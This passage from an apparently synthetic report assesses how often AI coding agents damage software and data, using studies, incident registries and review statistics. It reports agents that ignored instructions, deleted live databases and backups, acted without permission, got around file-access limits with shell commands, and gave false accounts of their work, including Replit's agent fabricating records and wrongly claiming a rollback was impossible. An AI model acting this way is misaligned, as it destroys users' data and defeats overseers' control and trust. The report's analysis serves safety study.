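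Khosravani and Mockus also found that pull requests and commits give very different pictures of how people use agents. A collection of pull requests misses 79% of the projects in which they found Claude Code commits, while a search of commits misses practically every project that uses Codex. Devin appears in both, but new features make up 45% of its classified pull requests and only 21% of its classified commits. A study that uses only one source therefore doesn't fairly sample what agents do.

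In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects and periods, up to November 2025. They identified commits that introduced bugs using SZZ, a method that traces the lines repaired in a bug fix back to the commit that last changed them. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal stages. In every stage, agAgents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain a bug-introducing commit, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last stage.

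This comparison is better matched than Kraishan's, but its bug tracing is poor. In the test by Rosa and colleagues, only 39% of the commits that this version of SZZ marked as introducing bugs had done so, and it found 67% of the commits that had. False marks in both groups make them look more alike. The agents' rate also dropped between the second and third stages, which could be because the models improved or because people had fewer months to find bugs in the later changes.

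Some researchers count warnings from programs that scan code. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers 4,762 agent pull requests that closed without any comments, nearly all from Codex. Of these, 30.6% increased the number of code-quality warnings and 9.7% reduced it, while 98.5% left the number of security warnings unchanged. The most common quality warnings were for duplicated code and overlong lines, which rarely cost anyone money. Kraishan scanned for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human ones. Warning counts are a poor measure of most kinds of damage, because a program that charges the wrong price can pass a scan without any warnings.

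### What happens during a session

Records of merged changes leave out errors that an agent corrects before the merge. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that, in a project written entirely by AI, 14.3% of the events checked had introduced an error, and that tests built by the same AI caught the errors before commit. They also leave out work that never becomes a pull request, such as the customer script. Session logs can cover both the corrected errors and the work done outside pull requests.

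In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The developers had chosen to publish their logs. The researchers counted a failure, which they call "misalignment", only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. An AI model read each session and proposed 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass removed those that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

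Sessions averaged 0.78 failure episodes each, but the failures were clustered. After a session with a failure, the next session in the same repository also had a failure 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. These figures imply that about four in ten sessions contained a failure.

| Consequence | Share of episodes | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.6 |
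| Lost time or trust only | 90.50% | 709 |
| Harm to the system, easy to reverse | 8.44% | 66 |
| Harm to the system, hard to reverse | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| Impossible to tell | 0.91% | 7 |

Most of the episodes in the third row would not count as damage here. They include any faulty change that a developer could quickly undo, even on a private copy of the code. In one episode, an agent added a test that expected the wrong year, and the test failed as soon as the developer ran it.

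The fourth row is a much closer measure of damage. It contains 11 episodes in which recovery took substantial rebuilding or was practically impossible. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password, and the agent's change to the cloud settings replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. Its next change would have deleted the accounts again. Other agents finalized a release without permission or deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

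Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. With so few episodes, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 1,000 and one in 3,700 by chance alone. Errors in the severity labels could matter more, since the AI judge agreed with the experts on severity in only 64% of the episodes they compared. The researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with a different model, which rated fewer than 2% of episodes hard to reverse, but that is a weak check on the original share of 0.07%. If the true share were close to 2%, such harm would occur about once in 64 sessions.

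The count also misses every failure that the developer did not notice or mention. If the customer script had deleted the father's record and the employee had closed the session satisfied, the log would contain no complaint. Errors that surface weeks later may do the most harm, and they are especially likely to be missing from the count.

Developers were also watching these agents. Of the problems that the logs showed had been solved, 91% were solved only after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. An agent working alone overnight would have no developer to object. The risk also depends on what the agent can access. Among episodes that harmed a system, the harm extended to outside services or data in 7.8% of those from command-line tools and 1.6% of those from code editors, where developers tend to supervise each step more closely.

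Failures per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents may have contributed, but so may the growing share of command-line sessions, which had fewer failures per message throughout. Among the remaining failures, the share involving agents that broke an explicit instruction or gave a false account of their work rose, while the share involving faulty code fell.

### Incidents in live systems

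Incidents are a more direct measure of harm than repairs or complaints. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers, including data from companies' incident-tracking systems. Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
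|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the monthly number of pull requests must have fallen by 54%. But the number merged per developer rose by 16.2%, so the teams would have had to lose about 60% of their developers.

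More likely, the figures come from different groups of companies. Faros AI included any measure for which it had data from at least six companies, and percentage changes can be very large for teams with very few incidents. If the number of developers stayed the same, the monthly figure implies that incidents per pull request rose by about 36%, which is close to the increase in bugs per pull request. Since the size of pull requests also grew by half, the rate per line may not have risen.

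Faros AI reports only percentage changes for incidents, so its data don't show the underlying incident rate. A tripling could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of changes or from 2% to 6%. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because a team's later quarters may differ in other ways, such as more customers or better record-keeping. Agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figures mostly describe developers using AI tools.

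DORA's 2025 survey, which relies on respondents' own estimates, also linked greater AI use to more instability. According to Faros AI, DORA concluded that good engineering practices offer some protection, but in Faros AI's own data the strongest organizations deteriorated as much as the rest. The results may differ because survey respondents have not yet noticed problems that already appear in incident logs, or because well-run organizations log more of their incidents.

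The newest record from a live system, *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), covers only eight database incidents over ten days at a company that sends marketing messages for other businesses. Pinto worked there and directed the agent, Claude Code. The eight were all the database incidents the team worked on with the agent in that period. The agent's first attempt succeeded in two cases and relieved only the symptom in one. In the other five, it began with a wrong explanation or fix.

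All five problems arose when several processes used the same data at once. The agent could read all of the code and run it on a test database, but it could not see which process was blocking which on the live system. A second developer had to approve every change, so some of the wrong fixes had also passed review. A reviewer who saw only the code would not have known which processes were blocked either.

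Because there were only eight incidents, the true share of false starts could be anywhere from about a quarter to 90%. Nobody recorded how engineers would have done without the agent. A cheaper model, which the company encourages its staff to use, did most of the work. A failed repair usually prolongs an existing problem rather than creating a new one, although some of the agent's attempts could have added new problems.

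Industry surveys, such as those from CloudBees and New Relic, count managers who recall a failure involving AI-written code, so they don't measure how often changes fail. Suppose that one change in 1,000 causes a failure. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year will have about ten failures, and almost any manager there could recall one. A company that makes 100 changes a year has only about a 10% chance of having any failure. The same failure rate could therefore produce a survey result of 10% or nearly 100%, depending on how many changes the respondents' companies make. The sponsors also sell products to address such failures. CloudBees sells software for managing releases, and New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems. Their surveys are reasonable evidence that managers are familiar with these failures, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often a change causes one.

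### Why the studies disagree

Each measure can be wrong in both directions, though usually one error is larger.

| Measure | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low | Likely error as an estimate of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified follow-up fixes | Many of the errors harmed no one | Misses late fixes and unnoticed errors | Too high |
| Reverts | Teams also undo changes for harmless reasons | Developers repair many errors without a revert | Unclear |
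| Bugs traced with SZZ | Marks many innocent changes | Misses omissions and unreported bugs | Too high |
| Warnings from code scans | Most concern style or structure | Cannot detect wrong business rules | Far too high for quality warnings |
| Developers' objections, all kinds | Most cost only time | Misses what the developer did not see | Far too high |
| Objections to harm that is hard to reverse | A few cases may have cost little | Misses harm that surfaces later | Too low |
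| Logged incidents | Some cause no material loss | Staff must notice and record the harm | Unclear |

The measures also count the same error differently, depending on how the team handles it. Suppose an agent's change breaks the mail-order company's checkout page. If the team restores the old version, the change counts as a revert. If the agent repairs it the next day, the repair counts as a follow-up fix. If the developer notices the error while the agent is still working and tells it to try again, the error appears only in the session log. A team that changes how it handles errors will therefore appear to improve by one measure and get worse by another, even if its agents make as many errors as before. At the company that He and colleagues followed, for instance, the share of reverts stayed roughly flat while human review fell, which could mean that quality held up or that developers repaired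 errors in other ways.

Most estimates of the error rate for agents' merged changes lie between about 0.5 and 1.6 times the human rate. Because the comparisons have weaknesses, there is no good evidence that merged agent changes from 2025 were much safer or much more dangerous than human ones.

These rates cover only changes that projects accepted. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Maintainers turn down pull requests for many reasons, but they presumably rejected some of the worst changes. A script that an agent writes and runs immediately gets no such review, so it could be considerably more likely to contain an error than a merged change.

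## Reported incidents of damage

Victims sometimes publish accounts of serious damage done by an AI agent. These accounts are weak evidence of how often such damage happens, but they explain how it happens in far more detail than a count of reverts or follow-up fixes. Four well-known cases from July 2025 to September 2026 can be compared by what the user wanted, what the agent ran, what it had access to, which check was missing, and how much of the loss the user could recover.

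### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software with a coding agent. Jason Lemkin was using it during a code freeze, when nothing should change, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent ran several commands without asking for approval and deleted the live database.

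Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports the loss of records for more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent also made up a database of 4,000 fictional people. It then reported that it had destroyed every version of the real database and that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company soon began offering separate databases for development and live use, so that an agent that ignores an instruction during development can damage only test data.

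### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a tool that shows customers their spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran, and the tool was unavailable for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. An anonymous source quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

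Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that significant changes normally need approval from several people, but Kiro inherited wider permissions than intended from the engineer in charge of it, so it could delete the environment without that approval.

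These accounts are compatible. Kiro chose a destructive solution, and the permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show whether an engineer would have. Whoever is to blame, the change belongs in any count of failed changes by AI agents. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

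### Amazon's shop and the disputed sign-off rule

A second dispute began in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's online shop. One lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from buying anything. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note, written for an engineering meeting, that described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

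Amazon says only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

According to the Financial Times, the note also introduced a rule that a more senior engineer must sign off any AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need such a sign-off. Roytburg cites CNBC reporting that the company planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean something narrower than a general rule. It is therefore unclear whether the rule took effect, and there is no public evidence on whether it reduced outages.

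Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it released no data that outsiders could check (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). It could settle much of the question by publishing how many AI-assisted and other changes it makes and how many of each cause an incident.

### PocketOS, April 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by lifeof_jer, the founder of the software company PocketOS, describes how the company lost its data. PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. With a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, the agent deleted the live database and all backups of the storage volume in nine seconds. That was too little time for anyone watching to understand the request and stop it.

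When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The post calls this a confession, but a model explaining its actions afterwards may only be producing a plausible account of what is in its log. The list is better evidence that written rules failed to prevent the deletion than it is of why the agent sent the request.

The backups would have protected PocketOS against a failed disk, but the agent could delete them in the same request as the database. The founder blames both Cursor and Railway. The post gives only the founder's side and was written the day after the deletion, so it doesn't show how much data the company eventually recovered.

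### The 48,000 files, September 2026

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock option prices. This case is the most similar to that of the mail-order company's customer script, because the agent wrote a script and ran it on files that mattered. The developer asked the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair tasks went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test folder called the "mirror".

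The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. These pointed to the developer's original files. When the agent cleaned up the mirror, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they led to. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

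The script deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were working files. It also damaged the project's repository in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

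Reading the script might not have revealed the problem, because a reader would also have needed to know that the mirror contained junctions. A dry run would probably have listed every file under its path in the mirror, which would have looked harmless. But the total would have been more than seven times the correct number, and even a crude limit on the number of deletions could have stopped the script.

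Unlike Replit's agent, this agent reported its mistake immediately. The title of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, comes from its message. The story is based on a single Reddit post that is no longer online, so the details are uncertain even though the reported numbers are exact.

### Access and irreversibility

| Case | What the agent could reach | A check that was missing |
|---|---|---|
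| Replit | The live database, despite the freeze | A freeze that software enforced |
| Kiro | More than Amazon intended | Approval by a second person |
| PocketOS | The live database and its backups | A backup that the agent could not delete |
| 48,000 files | The original files, through the junctions | A copy on another machine |

Only the approval in the second row might have involved reading code. The other checks would have restricted what the agent could reach or kept a copy out of its reach. They could have made a mistake less likely to cause a material loss (*m* in the formula for damaging changes), but not less likely to happen (*e*). The right check is easier to identify after an incident than before it.

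OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, according to an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the computer's setting for the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the *sandbox*, which restricts the files its commands can touch. The same mistake inside a sandbox would usually destroy much less.

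Access limits only help if they cover every way of reaching the data. In the study of file damage described below, some agents that could not read or delete a file with their built-in tools used an ordinary command to do the same thing. This workaround was a factor in 77 of the 290 reports.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Several research groups have collected incidents systematically. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all of them.

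The registry separates *realized harm*, where a person or organization suffered a consequence, from *demonstrated capability*, where someone showed only that harm was possible. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. An email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as demonstrated capability, because researchers showed that it worked but nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
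|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed so that a vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realized harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%). This percentage depends mostly on how many records come from security researchers, who usually publish weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding those 75 records raises the share of these generative AI records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

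More autonomy may well be more dangerous, but because of the same problem, comparing the 336 records can't show it. Harm was realized in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but most of the records about assistants describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed. Among failures with no attacker, all four records about assistants involved realized harm, as did 13 of the 16 about fully autonomous systems.

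By this report's count, only 38 of the registry's 487 records are relevant here, meaning that a generative AI system acted and there was no attacker. Of these, 34 involved actual harm. The registry cannot be used to test whether broader tool access makes incidents worse, because tool access is listed as "unknown" in every record. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The researchers disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

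### Complaints on GitHub

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for harm from ordinary use, without an attacker. They collected 16,586 issues from 13 GitHub projects, including Claude Code. Three AI models picked out 789 candidates by majority vote. The researchers then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had not affected anyone's system, leaving 547 incidents.

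An incident could have several consequences, so these percentages add up to more than 100%:

| Consequence | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System degradation | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1% |
| Security breach | 101 | 18.5% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8% |

In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work. In another, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database meant for large companies. Nobody noticed until six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. A spending limit would have helped, but a test or a rollback would not have, because the system presumably worked and no data was lost.

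The most common type of failure was the agent disobeying an instruction, which happened in 40% of incidents. In a quarter of incidents, the agent destroyed something without authorization.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 incidents (27%) as critical, the level for immediate and irreversible harm. Tang and colleagues examined session logs, and only 0.07% of the failures they found were hard to reverse. The definitions differ, but the gap is mostly what one would expect from the way people report problems. Developers are much more likely to file an issue after losing three weeks of work than after correcting a bad test written by an agent.

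More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that agents are more dangerous when their task lets them change a system. This is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it, because developers may use agents for these tasks most often. The researchers acknowledge that their figures describe reported incidents, not the risk of each task. They also note that about two thirds of the reported failures in these tasks were severe, a larger share than for documentation or optimization. This is better evidence for their argument, though developers may report minor problems more readily for some tasks than for others.

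### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

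Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, 49 described attacks that had only been demonstrated, and 83 described weaknesses that had not been shown to do harm. Across the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote or altered files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on.

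Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, the results were as follows:

- 31% were easy to reverse, for example with a single Git command.
- 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup.
- 17% caused a partial permanent loss.
- 23% caused a total permanent loss.

The last two add up to the 40% that were unrecoverable. That share is probably higher than it would be across all file damage, since people who get everything back have less reason to complain. Leaked secrets also count as permanent, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

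Some of the 290 reports had more than one cause. The model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions in 168, the program around it did not provide enough protection in 218, and the user's approval played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 31 reports, the user had approved a command without enough information to know what it would do. For example, an approval prompt may show a script's name but not its contents.

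Zhong and colleagues then built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. It might well have saved the 48,000 files, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose data was on another company's computers.

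### Thirty years of spreadsheet failures

Spreadsheet failures have a much longer public record. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) keeps an archive of failures reported in the media, which it calls "horror stories". *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) adds recent cases to the archive, removes duplicates and doubtful entries, and classifies the remaining 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. ChatGPT suggested an initial classification, which the researchers corrected case by case.

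Of the 121 incidents, 71 (59%) began with an ordinary mistake. Thorne and Collins count 35 errors in formulas or logic, 19 in data entry and 17 in moving or rearranging data. In 2003, a cut-and-paste mistake misaligned a power company's bids for contracts and cost the company $24 million. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million caused by one wrong date.

Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm usually depended more on the importance of the spreadsheet than on the size of the error. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. A similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led only to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. Similarly, one bad release at Amazon can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026).

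The archive is weak evidence for this conclusion on its own, because a large error in an unimportant spreadsheet would rarely make the news. But it fits the audits by Powell and colleagues, where an error of a few percent could amount to millions of dollars.

The command that deletes a test folder can also delete a company's records, and whether an agent can reach those records depends largely on its permissions. An employee who asks a coding agent to tidy a database may not consider the task important, just as the author of a small spreadsheet may not expect it to be used to set a tax rate.

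Thorne and Collins put 32 of the 121 incidents in categories that don't require a calculation error. In the most serious of these, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants. An agent that copies passwords into a log can do similar harm even if its code produces correct results.

The clearest difference is how quickly the errors were noticed. Crypto.com sent a customer A$10.5 million by mistake and took seven months to notice. An error in a design spreadsheet for an Edinburgh children's hospital went undetected for eight years and led to £16 million of repairs. The deletions at PocketOS and in the mirror folder took seconds or minutes, and their victims learned of them almost immediately. Some of this difference may be temporary, because coding agents have not been in wide use long enough for one of their errors to go undetected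 for eight years.

### Why the lists do not give a rate

Incident lists are useful for showing how damage happens and which checks could have prevented it, and they can also reveal what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test with 1,054 cases of agents handling material from an attacker. InjecAgent has no cases of an agent doing harm without an attacker, although the registry has 92 such failures.

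A list of reported incidents can give a rough idea of how bad incidents get, though bad incidents are more likely to appear in it. It can't show how often agents cause damage, because it leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong and the damage that nobody reported.

Suppose that developers ran 100 million agent sessions during the period that Zhong and colleagues studied. The 158 incidents with confirmed harm would fit very different rates of damage:

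| Share of damage that people reported publicly | Implied rate of damage |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 630,000 sessions |
| 1 in 100 incidents | 1 in 6,300 sessions |
| 1 in 10,000 incidents | 1 in 63 sessions |

The true number of sessions is also unknown, which makes the range wider still.

Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but these counts don't show which product is more dangerous. Claude Code may have had more users, or its users may have been more likely to complain on GitHub, where most of the reports came from.

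Trends over time are also unreliable. The spreadsheet archive has 42 incidents from 2020 to 2026, compared with 27 from the previous five years. But Thorne and Collins searched specifically for cases from mid-2024 onwards and added 28 to the catalogue, so the increase could come entirely from their extra search.

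## Whether review can keep up with AI-written changes

Careful reviewers read about 100 to 200 lines an hour, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If AI multiplies the amount of code a company produces, it must find more reviewers, let reviewers read faster or leave some changes unread. The software company followed by He and colleagues seems to have done all three.

### A company that doubled its output

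In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. He and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests from a group of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

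| | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People who reviewed (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The percentages understate how much more code went without human review. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By spring 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

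The number of pull requests that people commented on rose from 39 of the original 100 to about 65 of those 310, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews a month that included a comment, but approved about twice as many pull requests as before without commenting. The records don't show whether each of these approvals followed a careful reading of a change with nothing wrong in it or no reading at all.

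AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjustment for author, month and size. The slowest tenth of changes with human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered mainly because more changes skipped the review queue.

### Lines per reviewer

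The study's monthly totals per developer suggest that each reviewer had about 2.3 times as many lines to review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the totals imply that the average pull request, with extreme cases capped, grew from about 250 to 290 lines. The median pull request became 1.7 times as long, which would put the increase at about 3.5 times, but that estimate is rougher because total reading depends on the average size.

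Both figures are based on the assumption that people review everything. If the changes that skipped human review were of typical size, the number of lines each reviewer was responsible for rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7.

The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025, before the target, and 12,505 in April 2026. If each developer also had to review that many lines of colleagues' code at 150 lines an hour, review would have taken 35 hours a month in early 2025 and 83 hours in April 2026, about half of all working time. The true requirement is lower because deleted lines and generated files need less attention, but reading every change carefully was already demanding before the target and would have left engineers far less time for other work by 2026.

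A reviewer who reads 150 lines an hour would have to read between 350 and 520 an hour to cover 2.3 to 3.5 times as many lines in the same time. In Russell's inspection data, people reading 450 lines an hour found fewer than half as many errors per line as people reading 150.

Meta has had similar growth. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines in a typical change merged by a person rose 106% in a year, and changes per developer rose 51%. Together these imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

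### Did quality hold up?

The company's reverts and follow-up fixes showed no sign of trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were mostly busier overall. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

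He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not conclude that quality held steady. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and developers may have given AI the safer work. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of pull requests rose by 1.8, so the percentage does not show the increase. Neither measure captures incidents or code that has become harder to maintain. The share of pull requests that merged also stayed about the same, but this is weak evidence of quality when the review that decides on a merge has become more lenient or automatic.

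The test for follow-up fixes is also very coarse, because the researchers did not know which files each change touched. After 45.5% of changes, the same author made a bug fix within a week, but most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The revert figures count changes that undo earlier ones, but they don't show whether the earlier changes were AI-written.

Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones in AI-written code. AI tools also write more uniform titles than people do, which makes their bug fixes easier to count, so some of the increase may not be real.

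### How people review agents' changes in open source

In open-source projects, most changes by coding agents have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by a human or an AI. Another 22.7% had only AI reviews, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

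In these figures, a change that a maintainer reads and merges without comment counts as unreviewed. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by people, so the figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular.

In those projects, though, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of human comments on changes by people. Duma and colleagues put nearly all other comments in one category, which includes "thanks" and "looks good to me" as well as criticism. So a pull request with several human comments may still contain no human judgment of the code.

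Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent-written changes by hand. Reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own corrections in 15.4% of them, and 79.1% showed no sign of either. Many of the changes in that second group may have needed no correction.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same account had submitted and merged 77.5% of merged changes written by AI agents, compared with 57.6% of those written by humans. Often this is probably someone who asked an agent for a change and then accepted it. If that person read the code first, the change was reviewed, but only by someone who already wanted it merged.

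*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human one. More than half said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves is enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, about twice as many as said so for a human one. Reviewers whose workload has doubled do not have time to do this.

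Behavior in experiments does not clearly match these answers. In one that Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. Apparently some reviewers accept changes they can't follow, which is risky when an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines in a minute.

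### How many errors AI reviewers find

Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 measured how well AI reviewers find known errors.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had found half of them during review and half after the merge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 changes that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes, each with one known defect.

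| Benchmark | Reviewer | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs people found before the merge | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs people found after the merge | 64% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Wrong changes that passed the usual tests | 55% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Best of nine systems | One known defect per change | 34% |
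| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | One known defect per change | 8% |

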